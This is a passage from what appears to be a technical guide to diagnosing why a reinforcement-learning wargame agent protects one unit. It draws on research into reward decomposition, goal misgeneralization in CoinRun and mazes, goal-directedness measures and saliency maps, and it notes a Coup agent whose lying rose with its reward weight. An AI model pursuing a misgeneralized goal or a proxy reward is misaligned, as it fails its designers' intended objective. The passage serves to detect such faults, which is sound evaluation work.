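In this position, saving Alder and sacrificing it bring equal reward when the bonus is 0.08/0.95, or about 0.084. With a bonus of 0.15, saving Alder brings more reward than sacrificing it (0.6825 against 0.62). The designers prefer the sacrifice, so the reward is at fault. With a bonus of 0.05, the sacrifice still brings more reward (0.62 against 0.5875), so something else causes the retreat, perhaps training or how the agent judges the position.

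The conclusion about the smaller bonus is less certain than the one about the larger. Dividing the interval for what the agent gives up by 0.95 gives a break-even weight between about 0.04 and 0.13, a range that includes the smaller bonus (0.05) but not the larger (0.15). If the developers played 4,000 continuations of each choice and got the same percentages, the range would narrow to about 0.06 to 0.11, and they could rule out the smaller bonus with more confidence.

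They should calculate total reward from the game's actual scoring code, not just from the bonuses they know about. If Alder's position on its hill happens to earn a reward for seeing the far bank, the total will include it even if nobody has noticed the connection. If the total is higher after the withdrawal but the agent wins less often, some term in the reward favours saving Alder.

The break-even weight also predicts when the agent should stop protecting Alder. If the survival rates are the same as here, a bonus of 0.05 can justify saving Alder in positions where the agent gives up less than 4.75 points (0.05 × 0.95) to do so. An agent that responds to the bonus should therefore save Alder in many positions where it gives up little, and sacrifice Alder where it would give up a lot. If it saves Alder just as often when that means giving up 20 points as when it means giving up 2, the bonus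 doesn't explain its choices.

### When the agent plays badly without the unit

So far the agent has played all the continuations. If it has rarely practised without Alder, it may lose games after the sacrifice that a better player would win, and the test would then underestimate what the agent gives up to save Alder. To avoid this, the developers should have a stronger player play both sets of continuations.

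Suppose that player wins 75% of games after the sacrifice and 58% after the withdrawal. Saving Alder now lowers the win rate by 17 points instead of 8. If Alder survives as often as before, the break-even weight rises to 0.179, so the bonus of 0.15 no longer makes saving Alder the better choice (0.7225 against 0.75). The bonus would favour the withdrawal only for a player that handles the rest of the game as poorly as this agent does. Removing the bonus might still be wise, because it could distort decisions where saving Alder lowers the win rate less, but the agent would also need practice playing without Alder.

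A stronger player can also win more games after saving Alder, so the win rate given up by saving it may fall instead. Either way, it is still useful to have the agent play out the game from both choices. If it clearly wins more often after sacrificing Alder, its decision to save the unit is hard to justify, because the sacrifice would have helped even at its present skill. If the two win rates are nearly equal, the result is ambiguous, since the sacrifice may be worthless or the agent may not know how to follow it up.

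Adding search, in which a program tries out possible moves and replies before choosing, can make it a stronger player. Tomašev and colleagues' results illustrate how much the strength of play can affect scores. When AlphaZero had a minute per move instead of a second, White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8% in classical chess and from 56.8% to 54.0% in Torpedo chess, a variant in which pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. Developers could likewise increase the amount of search in steps, measure what the agent gives up to save a unit at each step, and see whether the result levels off.

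The search should optimize only for winning, and it shouldn't use the agent's critic to evaluate unfinished games. If the critic's value estimates are too low for positions without Alder, a search that uses them will have the same bias. Playing each line to the end avoids this but takes longer.

Sometimes no stronger player exists and the game is too large to search. Human experts can play some of the continuations, though rarely enough of them for a narrow interval. The developers can also use positions from the last few turns, where a short search can cover most of what might happen and there is little time left to play badly. Or they can train a copy of the agent from positions just after the sacrifice, rewarding it only for winning, until its win rate stops rising. The copy needs the same amount of practice from positions after the withdrawal, or the comparison will favour the sacrifice.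 If none of this is possible, the developers should report that this agent gives up 8 points to save the unit and leave open how much a better player would give up.

### What a unit is worth for winning

How much the agent gives up to protect a unit depends on the position. Developers may also want to know whether Alder's instrumental value is higher than Unit 5's on average across many positions. Chess players have long used such averages. A common scale counts a knight or bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

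Tomašev and colleagues derived a similar scale from 10,000 AlphaZero games played at a second per move. For positions in those games, they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had than the other. They then fitted a model that predicts the result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) from those differences alone:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅)

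Here d₁ to d₅ are the differences for the five kinds of piece, w₁ to w₅ are their weights, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives the value of each piece in pawns. AlphaZero had learned from game results without human guidance, yet the values came out close to the traditional ones in classical chess. They changed when the rules did:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
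|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The other pieces lose value relative to pawns because the new rules make pawns stronger. A list of unit values from one scenario or version of a wargame may therefore be wrong for the next. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games don't capture the full variety of human play and tend to last longer. They add that a piece's value in classical chess varies with the position and the stage of the game.

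At the crossing, the developers could record which units are alive at turn 15 and fit a model that predicts whether the side wins. But Alder dies in only 20 of the 500 games. Even if all 20 deaths came before turn 15 and the side won 8 of those games, its win rate without Alder would be uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. The estimate would also be biased if the agent gives up Alder only when the battle is already going badly, because losing Alder would appear to cause defeats that would have happened anyway.

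Removing units from saved games avoids both problems. The developers take a few hundred positions at turn 15, delete Alder from each, and have the agent play on. They repeat this with Unit 5 deleted, and again with nothing deleted. If deleting Alder lowers the win rate by 9 points and deleting Unit 5 lowers it by 8, Alder's usefulness hardly explains why it dies so much less often than Unit 5. The developers should also repeat the test with a stronger player, because an agent that plays badly without Alder would make Alder look more valuable than it is.

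### Splitting reward by source

If total reward favours saving Alder, the developers need to find the term responsible. In the replays, they can simply add up each term separately. Reward decomposition does something similar for the agent's own predictions. Instead of one estimate of future reward for each move, the agent learns one for each term, and the estimates add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

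Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these estimates to explain why an agent prefers one move to another. They subtract the rejected move's estimates from the chosen move's, term by term, then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose that, compared with holding, withdrawing Alder changes the expected reward by −0.08 for winning, −0.03 for damage to the enemy, +0.02 for the other units' survival and +0.14 for Alder's survival. The disadvantages total 0.11, so Alder's survival alone outweighs them.

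Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Two of their agents learned to land safely, but the agents' decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, such as those for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their decisions, even near the ground. The researchers knew of no other way to discover this, but adding up the reward terms in forced continuations should reveal much the same thing without special training.

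A reward term can have a large estimated value but almost no influence on the agent's choice, if the estimate is about the same whatever the agent does. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) measures a term's influence by how much the agent's choice would shift without it. If Alder would survive equally often after either move, its bonus can't affect the choice, however large it is. In the paper's version of Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence.

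The estimates can be wrong, and one way of learning them is unsound. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested learning methods in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the true values. Two methods came very close to those values. An older method, HRA, did not, because it learned each term as if the agent would pursue only that term from then on. Its agent stopped beside the treasure and kept walking into a wall. HRA had estimated the gold term as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the treasure term as if it would take the treasure, so staying in the game appeared to earn both. At the crossing, HRA could likewise add the wins from sacrificing Alder later to the bonus for never sacrificing it.

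Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that even when HRA plays well, its separate estimates don't describe what the agent will do. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses HRA and describes a check that it learns about as well as ordinary training in a driving task, but good performance doesn't rule out this fault.

Checking the agent's estimates against the replays can show that it protects a unit because it predicts outcomes badly. MacGlashan and colleagues compared each term's predicted reward with the reward their lander then received, and found that its predictions of the landing reward went wrong after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving that reward, and the agent's input didn't include how long it had been waiting. Suppose the agent at the crossing predicts a 45% chance of winning if Alder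 holds, but holding wins about 62% of the time when either the agent or a stronger player plays on from there. If the agent correctly predicts 54% for the withdrawal, it has underrated the sacrifice, which would explain the retreat without any bonus for saving Alder.

Existing agents often have only a single estimate. Retraining an agent with separate estimates produces a new agent that might not protect Alder. MacGlashan and colleagues also found that a simple version of their method performed worse than ordinary training until they made two corrections. It is safer to leave the agent's policy unchanged and train separate predictors on games it plays. Each unit's survival needs its own predictor, because a single term for "friendly units" can't distinguish Alder from Unit 5.

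If the scoring code mixes the terms together, a language model may be able to separate them. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the reward function to return each part separately. The developers should run the old and new code on the same games and check that the parts add up to the original reward. The TalkToAgent system also splits the estimate by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) likewise predicts the outcomes expected at successive future steps, for both chosen and rejected moves. Splitting by time would separate a bonus for Alder's survival at turn 30 from the reward given every turn for seeing the far bank.

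### An agent that overestimated harm to its friends

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study close to Alder's case, which tested whether such explanations help people understand an agent. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent attacked one of four objects on each turn. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harming friendly units. The agent estimated each of six types of reward separately.

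The 124 participants had no training in AI. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, while the others saw bars for the six estimates, saliency maps, or both. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen the bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). Between individual groups, those who saw both bars and saliency maps showed the clearest gain over those who got no explanation (p = 0.005).

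The bars also showed, as the agent's moves did not, that it often predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other target. The researchers traced the error to training, when the agent had made some moves at random and sometimes hit its friends. Its estimates still reflected those accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

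An agent at the crossing could overestimate the danger to Alder in the same way. If random moves during training often left Alder exposed, the agent might expect to lose it in positions that are now safe, and withdraw early. Comparing the agent's predicted survival rate for Alder with the rate in the replays would reveal this.

People watching the game made a different mistake when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened a friendly unit. In that decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly. Many had expected it to attack the tank, some because the tank was weak and others because it endangered a friendly unit. So viewers may expect an agent to protect its own side even when its estimates favour another action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that the combined explanation,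 which gave people more information, was disproportionately demanding, and that people who saw it sometimes predicted the next move worse than every other group.

### Hiding one term when the agent chooses

Once an agent has a separate estimate for each reward term, developers can change how much each one counts without retraining. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) multiply each estimate by a weight and have the agent choose the move with the highest weighted total. A weight of 0 removes a term from the total, and a negative weight turns a reward into a penalty.

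With the bonus of 0.15 and accurate estimates, the agent at the crossing values withdrawing at 0.6825 and holding at 0.62, so it withdraws. If the developers remove the survival term, the value of withdrawing falls to 0.54 and the agent holds. The choice changes when the survival term is multiplied by less than about 0.56, the point at which the bonus falls to its break-even value of 0.084. The developers can repeat this calculation for every recorded position in which the agent saved Alder and count how many choices change, without playing another game.

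Keane and colleagues tried masking on Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. The agent learned a separate estimate for each of four rewards: 10 points for winning, and 1 point each for successfully lying, challenging a lie, and baiting an opponent into a wrong challenge. During training, only the estimate for winning affected its choices. The researchers then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and played 5,000 games at each setting. As the weight rose above zero, the agent's win rate fell steadily. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies. Negative weights reduced lying to almost nothing with little effect on the win rate. The pattern was similar when the researchers reselected the opponents to be harder for each version of the agent.

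Hiding Alder's bonus would be different, because it removes a term that affected the agent's choices throughout training. Keane and colleagues didn't test that. The remaining estimates would still describe the old policy, which saves Alder whenever it can. The agent's estimate of winning might therefore be wrong for the way it now plays, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that reweighting can't be used to predict what an agent would learn if it trained with the new weights. If the agent stops saving Alder once the term is hidden, the bonus was probably changing its decisions. If it still saves Alder, its estimate of winning without Alder may be too low.

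Masking works only for agents that choose moves by comparing estimates. Keane and colleagues don't know how to extend it to agents with a separate policy network. These agents can keep withdrawing Alder whatever weights developers give the critic's estimates. Developers can still test them by forcing both choices and adding up the reward from each term.

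## Testing the agent where possible goals disagree

Forced continuations show how much the agent gives up when it saves Alder, but not what its goal is. More replays may not help. Suppose the recorded games contain 100 positions in which an enemy threatens Alder, and withdrawing Alder is the best move for winning in 95 of them. An agent pursuing only victory and one pursuing only Alder's survival would make the same choice in all 95, and a few mistakes could hide the difference in the other five. The developers need positions in which the two goals require different moves.

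### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If the agent plays perfectly, a reward R fits its policy π whenever no other move would have been better:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every move a

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return under R from making move a in state s and following π afterwards. Many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes no move better than any other. Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in one of the first papers on the method.

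Some ambiguity about the agent's goal is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Ambiguity also arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Citing earlier work by Amin and Singh, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this second kind disappears if the observer sees perfect play in a wide enough range of environments. This is the reason to test the agent in new positions.

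But agents don't play perfectly, and an observer may not know how they fall short. To study this problem, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward R into a policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So the retreats fit an agent that values Alder and plays well, but they fit equally well an agent that wants Alder dead and always picks the worst move for that purpose. Both descriptions predict the same move in every possible position, so no test can tell them apart.

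Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two accounts of Alder's retreats are about equally simple. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the length of a description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that some absurd pairings of planner and reward are simpler than the sensible one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone can't supply. The developers at the crossing can reasonably assume that the agent usually picks moves that serve its goal, whatever that goal is, because training made it better at getting what it was rewarded for.

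Even then, they don't need to identify the reward completely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity remains with several kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, and whether it matters for a given use of the reward. For example, watching a perfect player would not reveal a potential based on Alder's survival, but nobody needs to know about it to predict that player's moves. A small plain bonus for survival does matter, but it changes a perfect player's choice only where saving Alder means giving up little else, so a test that used only large sacrifices would miss it.

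### CoinRun

The standard example of a test in which two goals disagree uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps.

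Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin. In all of these levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour. Winning and keeping Alder alive might overlap in the same way in most training games at the crossing. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the character could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This result was consistent across ten random seeds.

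An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the moved coin less often than this estimate implied, so they may not have ignored it entirely. The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the shares of these levels as 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%. A share of 2% was enough to make the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further.

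Both versions show the failure rates only in a graph. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the basic experiment and published exact figures from 50,000 test levels, though they scored the agents differently:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Trained on the average of two inferred goals | 65.42% |
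| Trained on the goal that a person picked from the two | 71.70% |

Without the first row, 59% might suggest that the agent wants the coin but often fails to reach it. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 points over random rightward moves is too large to be chance with so many levels, but its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain it. Watching the agent gave clearer evidence. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The last two rows come from the researchers' own method, which finds candidate goals by comparing images from the old and new levels. The method is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check those results.

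Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" as the goal, but the agents might still have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or simply moving right. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. At the crossing, too, the policy and the critic could have learned different things about Alder.

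Later studies varied the training conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in it. The 2% result has not proved to be a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that could expose a wrong goal in three grid games. Ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Developers therefore can't assume that a few training games won without Alder taught the agent that Alder is dispensable.

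In the small game described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the goal is always in the top right corner during training, and the lava never moves. The tests change the positions of both. The policy is a decision tree, so a person can also find its mistake by reading the tree's rules.

### Building the positions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define which levels can expose a wrong goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. If a win is worth 1, a position where protecting Alder perfectly lowers the win rate by at least 8 percentage points is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.08.

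At the crossing, the developers could build four kinds of position:

- **Alder is irrelevant.** Alder is far from the river and can no longer affect the result. An enemy threatens it, and Unit 6 can rescue it only by leaving the ford, which makes a win less likely.
- **Alder's survival is harmful.** On turn 30 the side holds the crossing only if Alder stays in the ford, where it will certainly die.
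- **Alder or Birch.** An enemy threatens both, Unit 6 can save only one, and they are equally useful to the defence.
- **The name without the role.** A unit called Alder waits in the rear while Unit 5 does Alder's usual job at the ford. Unit 6 can save only one of them.

The table shows what five kinds of agent should do.

| What the agent pursues | Alder irrelevant | Survival harmful | Alder or Birch | Name without role |
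|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only | Leaves Alder | Sacrifices Alder | Saves either | Saves Unit 5 |
| Alder's survival | Rescues Alder | Withdraws Alder | Saves Alder | Saves Alder |
| Survival of whichever unit holds the ford | Leaves Alder | Withdraws Alder | Saves either | Saves Unit 5 |
| Survival of all its units | Rescues Alder | Withdraws Alder | Saves either | Saves either |
| Winning, but it underrates its chances without Alder | May rescue Alder | Sacrifices Alder | May favour Alder | May favour Alder |

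In the first position, Unit 6 must have a better move for winning than the rescue. Otherwise, an agent that pursued only winning would have no reason to prefer either move, and a rescue would reveal little. The harmful position comes on the last turn so that an agent that merely underrates its chances without Alder has no reason to refuse the sacrifice.

An agent with no preference ("saves either") may still always save the unit that comes first in its input, so the developers should swap the units' slots in half the tests. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, had a strong preference of this harmless kind, choosing a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Similarly, an agent that always saves Alder rather than Birch may still give up Alder whenever that helps it win.

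Real agents may also pursue a mixture of goals, such as winning with a small weight on Alder's survival. The developers can look for this by changing one feature of a position at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an agent on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places, and mapped where it succeeded. At the crossing, the developers could keep the units in place and vary only how much sacrificing Alder improves the chance of winning, to find the point where the agent stops saving Alder.

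All these positions depend on someone having thought of the right candidate goals, but a search can find other positions without them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to find training levels with high regret, meaning that the agent earned much less than the best possible return. The search usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than chance, without any information about the wrong goal. Developers could use the same kind of search to find test positions. The search worked poorly in one version of the keys-and-chests game, probably because the program had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's past results, which were too low.

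None of these tests shows where a goal came from, because an agent trained with a large bonus for Alder's survival would behave the same way in all four positions as one that came to value Alder by accident. To tell them apart, the developers have to check the scoring code.

### Weighing the evidence

Suppose the developers build 20 positions in which Alder is irrelevant. They expect an agent that pursues only winning to rescue Alder in 10% of them by mistake, and an agent that values Alder to rescue it in 80%. The agent rescues Alder 14 times. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that result is under the two explanations:

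(0.8/0.1)¹⁴ × (0.2/0.9)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁸

Each rescue multiplies by 8 the odds that the agent values Alder, and each position without a rescue divides them by 4.5. Together, the results multiply the odds by about 500 million. Someone who first thought the other explanation a thousand times more likely should now think it about 500,000 times more likely that the agent values Alder.

Twenty positions can't justify that much confidence, because the ratio depends heavily on the two expected rates, which are still guesses. If an agent that pursues only winning would make the rescue 40% of the time, perhaps because it is bad at judging how much Unit 6 is needed at the ford, the ratio from the same 14 rescues is only about 22 to 1 in favour of the agent valuing Alder. The developers can improve on these guesses by running reference agents through the same positions, including one trained to protect Alder.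 They can also count how often the agent under test rescues Unit 5 in matching positions.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 20 trials were ten positions played twice, and the agent always repeated its first choice, the developers would have seen only 7 rescues in 10, and the ratio would fall to its square root, about 23,000 to 1. A flaw common to all the positions is worse. If Unit 6 can always return to the ford in time, the agent gives up nothing by making the rescue, and a thousand more positions of the same design will be as uninformative as the first 20.

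A likelihood ratio also compares only the explanations someone has included. If the agent had rescued Alder 9 times in 20, the ratio would still favour valuing Alder by about 9 to 1. Yet an agent with the 80% rescue rate which that explanation predicts would make 9 or fewer rescues less than once in a thousand tests, and an agent with the rival explanation's 10% rate would make 9 or more even less often. It would be sensible to conclude that both explanations are wrong. Even with 14 rescues, a third explanation may fit just as well or better. If an agent that underrates its chances without Alder would make the rescue 70% of the time, the result favours that explanation over valuing Alder by 1.8 to 1. The last-turn sacrifice separates those two explanations much better than more positions of this kind would.

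### Wrong goal or plain incompetence

An agent in an unfamiliar position may fail to make a sacrifice because it can't find the right moves. Langosco and colleagues counted such capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from runs in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. In those runs, the agent could play well but was pursuing something else.

The developers can make the same distinction by running each position again with Unit 5 in Alder's place. If the agent sacrifices Unit 5 and wins in 17 of 20 positions, but sacrifices Alder in only 3, it is able to carry out the sacrifice. If it sacrifices Unit 5 in only 4, the positions are probably too hard for it, and its failure to sacrifice Alder is weak evidence about its goal.

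*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes similar precautions with a language model that moves around a grid. The researchers first gave it ordinary capability tests, then changed the grid without making the task harder or easier. At the crossing, the developers could likewise mirror the map left to right. If the agent protects Alder in only one version, it may be following a habit tied to the layout.

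Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test, based on work by Orseau and colleagues, which asks whether an "agent" or a "device" better explains a path. An agent heads for some goal, with occasional random moves. A device follows a fixed rule, here one that depends only on what is directly in front of it. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

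where p_agent is the probability of the path averaged over all the possible goals, and p_device is its probability averaged over all the possible rules. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position scored 0.9999. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route scored 0.07. Paths to the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so the test has to be combined with the reward the agent earned. The researchers generated all these paths themselves, which means they knew the right answers in advance. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible list of possible goals.

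### Measures of goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning asks which goal an agent pursues. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far a given goal explains what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function U, which scores outcomes. For each average score that a policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it with the most random behaviour possible. They then find which of these model policies, π*, best predicts the agent's moves:

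MEG = max over π* of the average of [log π*(move) − log(1/n)], summed over decisions

where n is the number of moves available. The second term subtracts what blind guessing would achieve. In their example, a mouse goes left or right to reach cheese. If it goes the right way 80% of the time, the measure is 0.19. If it always does, the measure is log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

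Doubling U or adding a constant doesn't change the result. If the agent can't affect U at all, the measure is zero. But an agent that always does the worst thing for U gets the same high value as one that always does the best thing, and this could mislead the developers. Suppose the agent withdraws Alder 90% of the time, whatever the position. In some positions withdrawing raises the chance of winning by 10 points, and in others it lowers it by 10 points. The measure then depends on which positions the developers use:

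| Positions used | MEG for saving Alder | MEG for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing helps to win | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Withdrawing hurts | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.37 | 0 |

Only the mixture separates the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention a correction that would also work here, which is to make the value negative when the agent does worse than random play. The second row would then show −0.37 for winning.

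The measure can also cover a family of utility functions when nobody knows which one to try. Its values can't be compared between games, because games with more decisions and more options allow higher values. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small experiments, and finding the model policies for a full strategy game would be much harder.

A low MEG value may also reflect poor skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a measure that allows for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. Random play scores 0 and full use of capabilities scores 1, even if the agent fails the task. In the forced continuations, the agent won 62% of games when Alder held the ford and 54% when it withdrew. If random play would win 5%, an agent that always withdrew would score (54 − 5)/(62 −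 5), or about 0.86, for winning. This score shows that the agent could win more often with the skill it already has, but it doesn't identify what the agent pursues instead. The score also depends on a correct estimate of the agent's capabilities, and a score above 1 would mean that the estimate was too low.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from an agent's behaviour or its internal workings. This objection is strongest when the question is whether a system really has goals. The developers only need to know whether "protects Alder" predicts the agent's moves better than "tries to win" does. They can write down what each description predicts for 50 new positions before running the agent on them, then count which is right more often.

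## Looking inside the agent

In all the tests so far, the developers change what the agent sees or does and record how it plays. But agents with different faults can make the same moves. Developers who have the trained network can also look for where in it Alder's identity affects a decision, which may give evidence for one cause over another.

The critic is the easiest part to interpret because its output is a prediction of reward. In one variant of the crossing, only a win earns reward, which is 1 with no discounting. The developers save a position at turn 15, make a copy with Alder deleted, and read the critic's estimate for each. Then they let the agent play 1,000 continuations from both.

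| Position | Critic's estimate | Actual win rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Alder | 0.71 | 0.66 | +0.05 |
| Without Alder | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Difference | 0.21 | 0.04 | +0.17 |

The critic overstates Alder's worth by 0.17, or between about 0.13 and 0.21 given the uncertainty in the win rates. Most of the overstatement comes from rating the position without Alder too low. We would expect this if the agent had rarely tried the sacrifice, so it points to an error of judgement.

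A careless comparison could produce a gap like this even if the critic is accurate. If the reward included a bonus of 0.15 for Alder's survival, and Alder survived 95% of the time, an accurate critic would add about 0.14 to the first position and nothing to the second. The developers would then wrongly conclude that the critic was inaccurate, when the fault was in the reward. Discounting can also create a gap, because with γ = 0.98 and 15 turns to go, a 66% chance of winning is worth only about 0.49. The developers should therefore compare the critic's estimate with the average discounted reward in the continuations rather than the win rate.

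They should also repeat the test on many positions, and with Unit 5 deleted instead. If the critic overstates Unit 5's worth by 0.15, it is probably bad at judging any position with five units, and that error doesn't explain why Alder is safer.

Suppose the critic's estimates are 0.62 for the position after Alder holds and 0.54 after Alder withdraws, and both match the forced continuations. If the policy still withdraws Alder, an error in the critic can't explain the retreat, so the developers should look for a tendency to withdraw in the policy itself.

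The policy may not share the critic's errors, as the CoinRun test with the passable wall showed. Langosco and colleagues also averaged that critic's estimates over 950 images, with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. If an agent chooses moves by comparing estimates, an error in them affects its play directly. If it has a separate policy, the developers need to check whether the behaviour occurs mainly where the critic makes the error. If the agent guards Alder just as closely where the critic values it correctly, something other than the critic's error must be causing the behaviour.

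### Saliency maps

There are several ways to make a saliency map, a picture that highlights what a network's output is most sensitive to. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another blurs a small region of the screen and measures how much the output changes, and a third hides whole objects instead.

Suppose a saliency map highlights the area around Alder whenever the agent orders a retreat. This shows that the choice depends on Alder, but not what the agent's goal is. The map could look the same whether the agent is trying to keep Alder safe or using Alder as bait.

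Atrey and colleagues found that researchers often drew conclusions of this kind without testing them. Of the 46 claims they collected, 40 went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed what it had learned. They then tested some claims of their own. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and researchers have often said that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks. A saliency map did highlight a tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. The tunnel was still there, so the highlight depended at least partly on location.

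Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in Amidar in several ways. The changes harmed the agent's play by different amounts, but the saliency map's highlight on the score followed nearly the same pattern each time. Similar maps can therefore accompany quite different play. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't explain behaviour on their own.

They recommend writing each hypothesis as a chain from the highlighted feature to what the agent has learned, and from there to what it does. At the crossing, the hypothesis might be that Alder's name is highlighted, the network has learned to recognise Alder, and it therefore withdraws Alder early. An identity swap can test this. If the hypothesis is right, both the highlight and the early retreats should follow the name.

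The criticism still applies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps on game agents as primarily exploratory. The second paper proposes using the maps more systematically and quantitatively. The developers at the crossing could measure what share of the total saliency falls on Alder in each saved version of the agent. A sudden rise would show which part of training to examine, but not its cause.

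### Editing the network's activity

Stronger evidence comes from changing something inside the network and watching what the agent does. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best example to follow. It examines a cheese-maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the upper right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the upper-right corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from where the two routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". So the agent seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it followed.

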